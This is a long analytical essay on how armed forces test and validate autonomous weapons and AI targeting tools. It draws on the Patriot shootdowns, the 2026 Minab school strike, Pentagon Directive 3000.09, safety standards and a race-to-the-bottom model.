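Patriot was almost perfect by the first measure, but nearly one in five of its engagements was a disaster by the second. Testers could not have calculated either figure from a trial that fired only at target missiles. To show with 95% confidence that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft on average in a similar campaign, they would need 3 × 41,000 = 123,000 friendly flights without an error.

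The investigators at least knew that something had gone wrong. The dead were British and American airmen whose governments wanted an explanation, and officials could question the soldiers who had fired.

### Who or what made the error at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Maven, the AI system at issue, is a decision-support system and did not make the Tomahawks autonomous weapons, since officers had drawn up the coordinates they flew to.

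Even the basic facts took a long time to establish. Just Security describes three strikes on the compound, while *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes two missiles hitting the school. More than 120 days after the attack, AP News (2026) could say only that at least one American missile had hit the school and that there was still no final accounting. The school was in a town, and there were satellite images and video of the attack. Investigators will seldom have as much evidence when a drone hits a lorry in a forest.

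The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to early evidence, officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian naval base, but fences separated the two by 2016. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A similar mistake happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data based partly on old maps.

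A week later, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who had built the target list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they say that the United States had compiled the list over decades and that military reviewers would normally have checked it again a day or two before an attack. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or simply finding the school on the internet.

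A Bloomberg investigation, summarised by Torpey, complicated the account in September. In it, officials described an unreleased Pentagon review. They said the site was entered into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had relied on Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, although it isn't clear why they expected it to. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

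Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may be right in a narrow sense, since the former officials in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, also say that AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed. Palantir's denial is compatible with the officials' complaint, because Maven could have passed verification and still failed validation, as it did not give a warning that some users needed. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence.

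It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. The wrong entry was years old, and officers working by hand might have used it too. But Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for checks. A safety record that allowed only one cause per strike would require a choice among three that depended on one another. A better record would list all three and count the strike however much of the blame belonged to the software.

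O'Connor gives 13,000 targets for the first month of the war, which is a rough measure of exposure, but nobody has published a full count of the wrong targets among them. The official findings on Minab have also been slow to appear. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand in July. By September, according to Bloomberg's sources, the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to hold it back until after the midterm elections.

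Outside investigators have established some things without it. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the school was not hit by a stray missile. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and the United States rejects its findings. The mission could examine where the missiles landed, but finding out how far officers had relied on Maven required testimony from inside the American armed forces.

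### Partial remedies

Simulation can help make up for the shortage of real attacks, but it is better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. Browne and Bailey suggest that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and a computer can run 3,000 without destroying any drones. However, the resulting error rate applies only to the simulated world. If nobody has modelled a lorry carrying a steel pipe, the simulated drone will never attack one. Testers can make simulation more trustworthy by using it to predict the results of real trials and disclosing how often the predictions were wrong, at least to inspectors with security clearance.

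Test ranges provide real weather, real radar and a unit that plays the enemy. They are expensive, and their ground is often less cluttered than a battlefield. Tests of cluster munitions, for instance, gave inaccurate estimates of how many would fail to explode in the field. For safety, ranges also have few civilians or passing aircraft, so testers have to simulate the bystanders they most want the weapon to avoid.

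Silent running deals with that problem better. The software runs beside human operators in real conditions and records what it would have attacked, but it cannot fire. This would have been especially valuable for Patriot, because every friendly flight would have tested whether the computer misidentified it as a missile. An army could have collected tens of thousands of such tests before the war without endangering any pilots.

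A disagreement between the software and the operator does not show which of them was wrong. If human analysts are right 84% of the time, as in the Pentagon's figures, even perfect software would disagree with them in 16% of cases. Somebody has to investigate the disagreements, and also a sample of the agreements, since the software and the operator may have made the same mistake. Silent running also can't show how an enemy will behave once the software controls the weapon, because the enemy has little reason to develop tricks against it before then.

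Armies can also limit what a weapon can do when it goes wrong. A separate program might stop the imaginary drone from leaving its box, flying for more than forty minutes or attacking anything outside a short list of targets. Richard and colleagues argue that testers can support narrow claims about such limits even when the evidence is too weak to support a general claim that a system is safe. Checking that a drone turns back at the edge of its box is much easier than checking that it will recognise every harvester. But an enemy may be able to shift where the drone places that edge by feeding it false satellite-navigation signals, and the drone could still mistake a harvester inside the box for a target.

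Recorded engagement data would help with nearly every difficulty described so far. For each attack, the drone could store its software version, its position, the last images from its camera and how it classified the target. Investigators could separate attacks made before a software update from those made after it, and discover mistakes that the brigade had missed. But the explosion would destroy the recorder, so the drone would have to transmit the data before impact, and the radio signal can be jammed or reveal the drone's position. Even a perfect recording ends at impact, so it may not show who was inside the building.

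### Whether accidents are inevitable

Some researchers doubt that any amount of testing could make a complex autonomous weapon safe enough. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, bases his argument on what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. If a weapon waits for approval before each attack, the operator can stop it after one mistake. An autonomous weapon may continue until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software may be making the same mistake elsewhere. Two weapons with the same error rate per attack can therefore carry very different risks.

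Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", as does *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, even when designers and operators are careful. The parts of such systems interact in ways the operators cannot see, and a problem in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. UNIDIR gives the Chernobyl meltdown and the loss of two space shuttles as examples, and expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled too.

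Scharre and UNIDIR differ on how much a human operator would help. Scharre regards a person who authorises each attack as a natural fail-safe. UNIDIR is more doubtful, because aerospace research has found that automation can increase operators' workload and leave them struggling to understand what the machine is doing. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tornado shootdown supports these doubts. The crew could have chosen not to fire, but they had a minute to decide and their screen showed a missile.

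The theory of normal accidents predicts that complex systems will eventually have accidents, but not how often. An inevitable accident may happen once a month or once a century. Airliners are complex too, and Scharre himself notes that autopilots have made flying safer. His argument is a good reason to limit how much damage one failure can do, but a defence ministry cannot use it to determine whether a particular weapon errs more or less often than 1 time in 1,000.

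People who defend existing autonomous weapons reply that the task can be narrow enough to test well. Their best example is missile defence at sea. An anti-ship missile flies fast and low towards the ship, few other objects behave like that, and there are usually no civilians nearby. Navies can repeat the trial with target drones, and the US Navy has used a remotely controlled former destroyer to test ship defences with nobody on board. This comes close to meeting the Pentagon test office's condition for comprehensive testing, that testers can describe the limits of the system's performance. Scharre also accepts that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings.

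The reply is persuasive for a ship alone on the open sea, but other ships or aircraft are often nearby. In February 1991 the Phalanx gun on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metallic strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target for it. Both crew members ejected safely, and investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early.

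Patriot also had a narrow task and did well against the Iraqi missiles, but it failed because of the thousands of friendly aircraft around them. A task is therefore narrow only if the surroundings are limited as well as the target. A navy that has tested a gun thoroughly in empty water still needs separate evidence before it switches on automatic mode near its own aircraft or a fishing fleet.

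## The testing that military rules already require

Armed forces' own rules require them to validate the safety of autonomous weapons before using them in battle, whatever happens in practice. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, an older safety standard requires engineers to list what could go wrong and how likely it is, and military lawyers must check that soldiers could use the weapon lawfully. But none of these rules specifies how often a weapon may attack the wrong target, and officials usually decide that in private.

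### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, does not ban any type of them. If the US Army wanted to buy the imaginary artillery-hunting drone, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development could begin: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At this stage they check the design and the plans. The drone has to stay within the area and time its commander intended, and break off the attack or ask an operator if it can't. The design has to account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the army needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

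The army then tests the drone. The Department of Defense wants to be confident that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which here would mean jamming, netting and plywood guns. Testers also have to look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. These requirements apply even if the army buys the drone through one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes.

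Senior officials review the drone again before it is fielded, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. This time they need test results and a completed legal review. They must also verify that someone will monitor the drone in service for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

When engineers later change the software, the army has to check that critical safety features still work, with automated tests where feasible. A large enough change may require the army to repeat operational testing of the whole system. If the enemy began to disguise farm lorries as guns and the army retrained the drone to cope, it would have to test the new version. It would also need both senior approvals again if the algorithms or the expected enemy tricks differed substantially from those that officials had approved.

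This is stricter in one respect than the federal rules for driverless cars, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The directive also has the Pentagon's test office set standards for collecting data from weapons in service, which is the start of a safety record. But it does not require that the data include exposure, such as the number of flights or attacks, or that anyone publish them.

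The directive also does not define what counts as passing a test. It describes minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any. Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly complains that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without making clear what is appropriate or who decides. Some vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers both naval guns and drones over farmland, since one error limit would not suit both, but officials could still set a limit for each weapon.

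There is some evidence that the monitoring is weaker in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI, but by February 2026 only three were filled. The survey does not show that the Pentagon broke the directive, because GAO asked about separate guidelines, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

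### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The attack has to be one that leaves little time or comes in overwhelming numbers.
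- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by attacking objects and not people.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that disables a drone's radio.

Weapons exempt from the senior review still have to pass tests. The Department of Defense says it requires extensive testing of every weapon, in addition to any senior review.

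The exemption for defensive weapons depends on what a weapon is for, regardless of how much friendly traffic surrounds it. It rests on the assumption that defensive weapons are safer, which is often true at sea, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably qualify too.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons can also depend on how people use them. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its operators follow procedures that make it likely that only their chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. If they launched the same missile into a valley without choosing a target, it would be working as an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to do this without approval, but an inspector could not tell the two uses apart by examining the missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons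 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update.

The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to decision-support systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Depending on the wording, this change could have made Maven subject to the testing rules before officers used it in the war against Iran.

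In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for a weapon. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements, and it sets no time limit.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the senior review works. As of March 2019, no weapon had needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon has since refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 version of the directive made approval easier by clarifying how to get it.

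### The update that was due in September

On June 5, 2026, five months after a Pentagon memo called for an "AI-first" force, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The new version was due by September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article published on the defence website War on the Rocks on September 23, still described the two-stage senior review as current. The 2023 text seems to remain in force, though the Pentagon may have an unreleased draft.

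The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives only general guidance on what should change. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to carry out rigorous testing, verification and validation. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but doesn't set an acceptable failure rate.

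A separate clause of the order may turn out to matter more. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which they may keep secret. These methods could fill a gap in Directive 3000.09, which requires tests of AI but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports, does not cover specific testing protocols.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a hurried update would leave less time for testing. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. He also pointed out that an adversary who found a flaw in a hastily fielded American weapon would have a reason to trigger it, because if the weapon killed civilians in an allied country,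 the ally might close its bases to American forces. Congress has also drafted its own provisions on the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### A robot sentry in the risk matrix

Directive 3000.09 relies on MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, for the engineering side of safety. The Pentagon first issued the standard in 1969, and the directive cites the 2012 edition. Under the standard, engineers estimate how bad the accident resulting from each hazard would be and how likely it is.

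The standard has four categories of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could leave somebody with a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, marginal if it could cost someone a day's work, and negligible if it could do less than that. The probability levels have names too, and an appendix suggests figures for them. Together they give a level of risk:

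| Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

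Imagine a ground robot with a machine gun that guards an outpost at night. Unlike the Ukrainian robot that a soldier steers by tablet, it has a sentry mode in which it fires at approaching people by itself. One hazard is that it will mistake a returning patrol for attackers. That could kill somebody, so the severity is catastrophic. Suppose the robot serves for 200 nights, meets four friendly patrols a night, and fires on one patrol in 2,000. It will then make 800 ÷ 2,000 = 0.4 such attacks on average over its life, and the chance of at least one is

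1 − e^−0.4 ≈ 33%

The hazard is frequent and catastrophic, so the risk is High.

Under the standard, engineers should remove a hazard if they can. If they can't, they should reduce it by design or add safety devices, and only then rely on warnings and training. Suppose they give soldiers radio tags that lock the gun, and the tags work 99 times in 100. The chance falls to about 0.4%, which still counts as "occasional", so the risk is still High. A second device that stops nine in ten of the remaining attacks lowers the chance to 0.04% and the risk to Serious. Reaching Medium would require another 400-fold reduction, so it would probably be easier to remove the sentry mode.

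The 0.04% figure applies to one robot. In a fleet of 500, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will fire on a patrol. The figure also depends on the two devices failing independently, and an enemy jammer might defeat both. The army could not confirm the figure by trial. By the rule of three, even showing that the chance was below 0.1% would take 3,000 robot lifetimes without an error, or 2.4 million meetings with patrols.

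According to the standard, engineers cannot estimate software failures from historical data as they can for hardware. The standard therefore also ranks software by how much control it has. The top category is software that acts autonomously, with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene in time. If such software could kill someone, engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this work, the standard treats the software as a High risk. If the robot only aimed, and a soldier had to complete the command to fire with independent safeguards in place, engineers could skip the analysis of the code.

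The extra work suits conventional software better than machine learning. An engineer can read the code that locks the gun and find a mistake in it, but the part that recognises people may consist of millions of numbers learned from examples. Reading those numbers would not reveal that the software confuses a patrol with attackers.

The army can still use a robot with a High risk if a more senior person signs for it. The service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, the executive in charge of a group of related programs accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the weapon's users must also formally agree. This gives the soldiers on patrol some protection, but a farmer who lives near the outpost has no representative. The matrix also classes an accident as catastrophic whether it kills one person or a hundred.

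### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers who conduct this review usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They may approve a weapon with restrictions, such as allowing its use only away from towns.

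More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but only about 20 are publicly known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. The United States is not a party, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Each state conducts its own reviews, normally through lawyers in its armed forces or defence ministry, and has no duty to publish the results. Russia is a party, so it should have reviewed the drones its forces used in Zaporizhzhia, but it has not made any review public.

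Article 36 sets no maximum failure rate because the rules that weapons are reviewed against set none. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, but a weapon can sometimes miss and still be lawful. The law also prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. Whether the harm is excessive depends on the place and the target, so using a drone that picks the wrong object in 1% of its attacks might be lawful on empty steppe but unlawful beside a market.

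This explains why the treaty gives no number, but a reviewer should still ask for the weapon's error rate. A lawyer who doesn't know whether the drone errs in 1% of its attacks or 20% cannot judge how much harm to expect. A serious weapons review therefore needs the same test data as the senior review, even if the lawyer's conclusion mentions no figures.

### Reviews at the speed of software

These procedures suit weapons that change every few years. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing and reviewing an AI system can take longer than producing its next version. In that case, a review that begins when the weapon is ready for use is out of date by the time it ends. If the review finds a defect, engineers may also have to redo every later version built on the faulty one.

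They would keep the rules, many of which exist because of past accidents, and have armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside weapons companies so that review runs alongside development. An adviser who had fought over farmland might have told the drone's makers about combine harvesters before they chose any training images. The proposal covers weapons reviews, the senior review under Directive 3000.09, and testing, because all three use much of the same evidence.

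The companies would decide when to take the advice, and Wood and Hamilton stress that the advisers would add no oversight. That should make companies more willing to accept the advisers, but it also lets a company in a hurry ignore them. An adviser who has spent a year helping to design a weapon may also find it hard to recommend rejecting it, so somebody else should make the final decision.

Even with continuous review, a weapon would still need fresh trials after a major software change. Advisers can help a company find mistakes earlier and keep its test records in order, but armed forces would still have to choose between updating a weapon every month and knowing its error rate precisely.

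### Britain's policy on dependable AI

In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, so a tool like Maven would fall under it whether or not it counts as a weapon. Each of the main defence organisations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and manage them throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Like the American directive, the policy sets no general limit on failures.

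Britain also has a stronger internal check on safety, so the people who want a piece of equipment aren't the only ones with a say on whether it is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An independent review blamed, among other things, a safety case that had missed the danger, and it called for a more independent regulator. The ministry now has a Defence Safety Authority, which sets safety rules, investigates serious accidents and can order units to stop dangerous activities. It has published many of its accident reports.

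However, the authority belongs to the ministry and answers to the defence secretary. It deals mainly with accidents that endanger British personnel or the public, and much less with harm to foreign civilians in an attack. It could investigate if a robot sentry shot a British patrol, but if a drone hit a farmhouse abroad, the armed forces would probably investigate it themselves.

### Who accepts the risk

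Military and civilian rules differ more in who judges the test results than in how much testing they require. Waymo wanted its cars on California's freeways, but the Department of Motor Vehicles, which neither buys robotaxis nor earns money from them, could remove them. When the US Army wants an armed robot, officials in the army's own acquisition chain accept the remaining risks. The senior review adds officials from outside the army, and the Pentagon's test office adds independent testers, although Hegseth cut the office's staff in 2025. All of these officials and testers work for the secretary of defense, who also wants the weapons.

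The public also sees much less of the evidence. Anyone can compare Waymo's injury crashes with the human baseline and decide whether the result is good enough, even though California has never set a maximum crash rate for driverless cars. The Pentagon's test office publishes yearly summaries on major weapons, but the Pentagon won't confirm whether a particular autonomous weapon has been through the senior review. It doesn't normally publish failure rates from combat or the level of failure it considers acceptable. An army could follow all these rules, measure its drone's error rate carefully and accept it, and the people living under the drone's flight path would have no way to find out the rate.

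## Whether armed forces will field autonomous weapons before validating them

People who expect armed forces to send autonomous weapons to war without validation usually reason like this:

1. The side that fields such weapons first gains a large advantage.
2. Validation takes time, so it delays that advantage.
3. Inside an armed force, the people who want speed can overrule the people who test.
4. Armed forces will therefore field autonomous weapons before anyone has validated them.

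There is good evidence from the United States that people who want speed can overrule testers. The advantage of being first is less certain, and validation could be faster than it is now. Armed forces also have selfish reasons to test, since a bad weapon can lose battles and kill their own troops. Those reasons are much weaker when the mistakes kill foreign civilians, so armed forces are most likely to field a weapon before validating it against errors of that kind.

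### A race in which teams give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its skill minus s, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

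Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − d, so it can expect a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It will stay behind as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and an e of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. Two equally skilled enemies take no precautions. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, surprisingly, that better information about each team's progress can too.

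The model's assumption of high enmity fits armies at war, but other parts of it fit autonomous weapons poorly. Its race ends when one team wins, but an enemy can copy a new weapon or find a way to stop it. Britain sent 49 tanks to the Somme in September 1916, before anyone had used one in battle. About a third failed to reach the starting line. The rest frightened German troops and helped capture some villages, but the attack did not break through, and the German army could start working on countermeasures.

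The teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, while an army can field ten drones, watch what they do and withdraw them. In the model, safety only slows a team down, but a brigade that validates a drone also learns whether it can hit its targets.

The biggest difference is who suffers from a failure. If an army's drones attack its own guns, the enemy benefits. Suppose a failure by the leader is worth 0.5 to the follower instead of nothing. The follower then has more reason to wait, and with complete enmity the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to (0.2 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47. Harm to foreign civilians has the opposite effect. Every team in the model loses from a disaster, so even a reckless one has some reason to be careful, but an army whose drone kills people at a gas station in an enemy city may lose almost nothing.

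Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, doubts that being first makes a country safer. In *Technology Roulette* (2018) he argues that complex new military technologies bring accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage, and that the effects can reach the country that built them as well as its rivals. He has little faith that human operators will prevent this. He does not expect armed forces to stop competing, but he wants them to plan for accidents, including their rivals', and to persuade their rivals to do the same.

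If he is right, armed forces have less reason to hurry than they think. The prediction could still come true, because leaders who believe in the advantage may hurry even if they are mistaken.

### How much time validation takes

American forces need an "authority to operate", mainly a security approval, before they can run new software on a military network. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, writes that this routinely takes three to six months or longer, while the Pentagon now wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Courtney says some of the work is repetition. If the Air Force had certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's results. They would need some new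 tests, because a ship's turbine is a different machine, but they could probably save months by using the Air Force's results.

Other delays are harder to avoid. The defence ministry that wanted 3,000 mock attacks without a mistake could hire more ranges and fly more drones at once, but it would still have to wait for foggy weather to test the drone in fog.

*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, a Responsible Statecraft article critical of the Pentagon, reports that independent assessments found that operational testing caused no undue delay or expense. This is plausible for a fighter jet that takes 15 years to develop, because a six-month trial adds little to that time, but it is less reassuring for a drone that the enemy will learn to defeat within six months.

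Even then, a trial can be worth the delay. Suppose a brigade launches 100 drones a month, and the enemy needs six months to find a defence. If the brigade skips validation and 25% of the drones hit their targets, it will score 150 hits. If it spends three months on validation and the improved drone hits 60% of the time, it will score 180 hits in the remaining three months, with half as many drones. Skipping validation would produce more hits only if the untested drone hit more than 30% of the time. This calculation counts only military success, so any harm the untested drones did to civilians or friendly troops would be a further reason to validate first.

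Testers can also start earlier. GAO's auditors told the Pentagon in December 2025 that its policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers from the start. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in a letter the following August that the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations. Validation therefore takes as long as it does partly because of how the Pentagon organises it.

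### The January memo and the June order

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told senior officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" they must eliminate, along with problems in data sharing, contracting and hiring. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive requirements not set by statute.

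Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, but he may have meant agreement between offices. In either case, he told officials to put speed first.

He also ordered measures of how quickly the priority projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and what it contributes to their missions. Future funding will depend largely on use and mission impact. The memo includes no measure of errors or unintended harm, so a manager who delays a launch to look for rare mistakes will score worse on speed and get no visible credit for finding them.

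Later that month Hegseth made the same point more bluntly in a speech at SpaceX. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him saying that barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

The memo covers everything from office chatbots to combat, and much of it has nothing to do with autonomous weapons. But its priority projects include Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. The board may also be able to waive testing rules for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute. Hegseth did not say whether it can, and he did not require the board to publish its waivers. The board cannot waive the federal law that bars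 full-rate production of a major weapon before operational testing is complete.

President Trump's order of June 5, 2026 is more balanced. Most of its deadlines concern faster adoption, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. But the White House also told agencies to make sure that military AI is "robust", and defined this to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. Testers could use that definition to insist on trials with plywood guns or jammed navigation. The order also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

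### Fewer testers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, while the office reviews their plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office was back up to 45 posts by September 2025.

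The order also cut off outside help. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank, had supplied the office with analysts and managed the test data. In a letter that CBS News obtained, the institute's head told staff that the Pentagon had terminated all of the institute's work for the office. The office's staff lost access to the test data for about two months.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left staff with more programs than they could handle, some in unfamiliar fields. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The staff have an interest in defending their office, but GAO also found gaps that one would expect from the staffing figures.

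Accounts conflict on how many programs the office still oversees. Warren's August 2026 letter describes a fall from 265 programs to 173, while Breaking Defense reports that there were 173 before the office removed 90. An earlier letter from Senator Warren's office says 94 programs were removed from a list of 251. In all three accounts, at least 90 programs left the list. Some had ended or merged, but officials dropped others because they decided oversight was no longer necessary. The earlier letter also cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the oversight office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

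Weapons on one of the Pentagon's fast purchasing routes receive even less oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 projects on that route. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational tests.

The Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million, according to Department of War budget tables. The tables do not show the earlier cut of nearly 80% that Warren's letter describes, since the 2026 figure is only 4% below that for 2025. Congress may have kept funding the office after Hegseth cut its staff.

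Members of both parties have objected. Ken Calvert, the Republican chairman of the House defence spending subcommittee, called Hegseth's decision "surprising" (Bloomberg News, 2026). In January 2026, lawmakers issued a statement praising the office for preventing "catastrophic failure", though it was not legally binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026). Congress also directed Hegseth to explain the cuts and, in the 2026 defence act, required him to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to Warren's letter, he had provided no justification by May.

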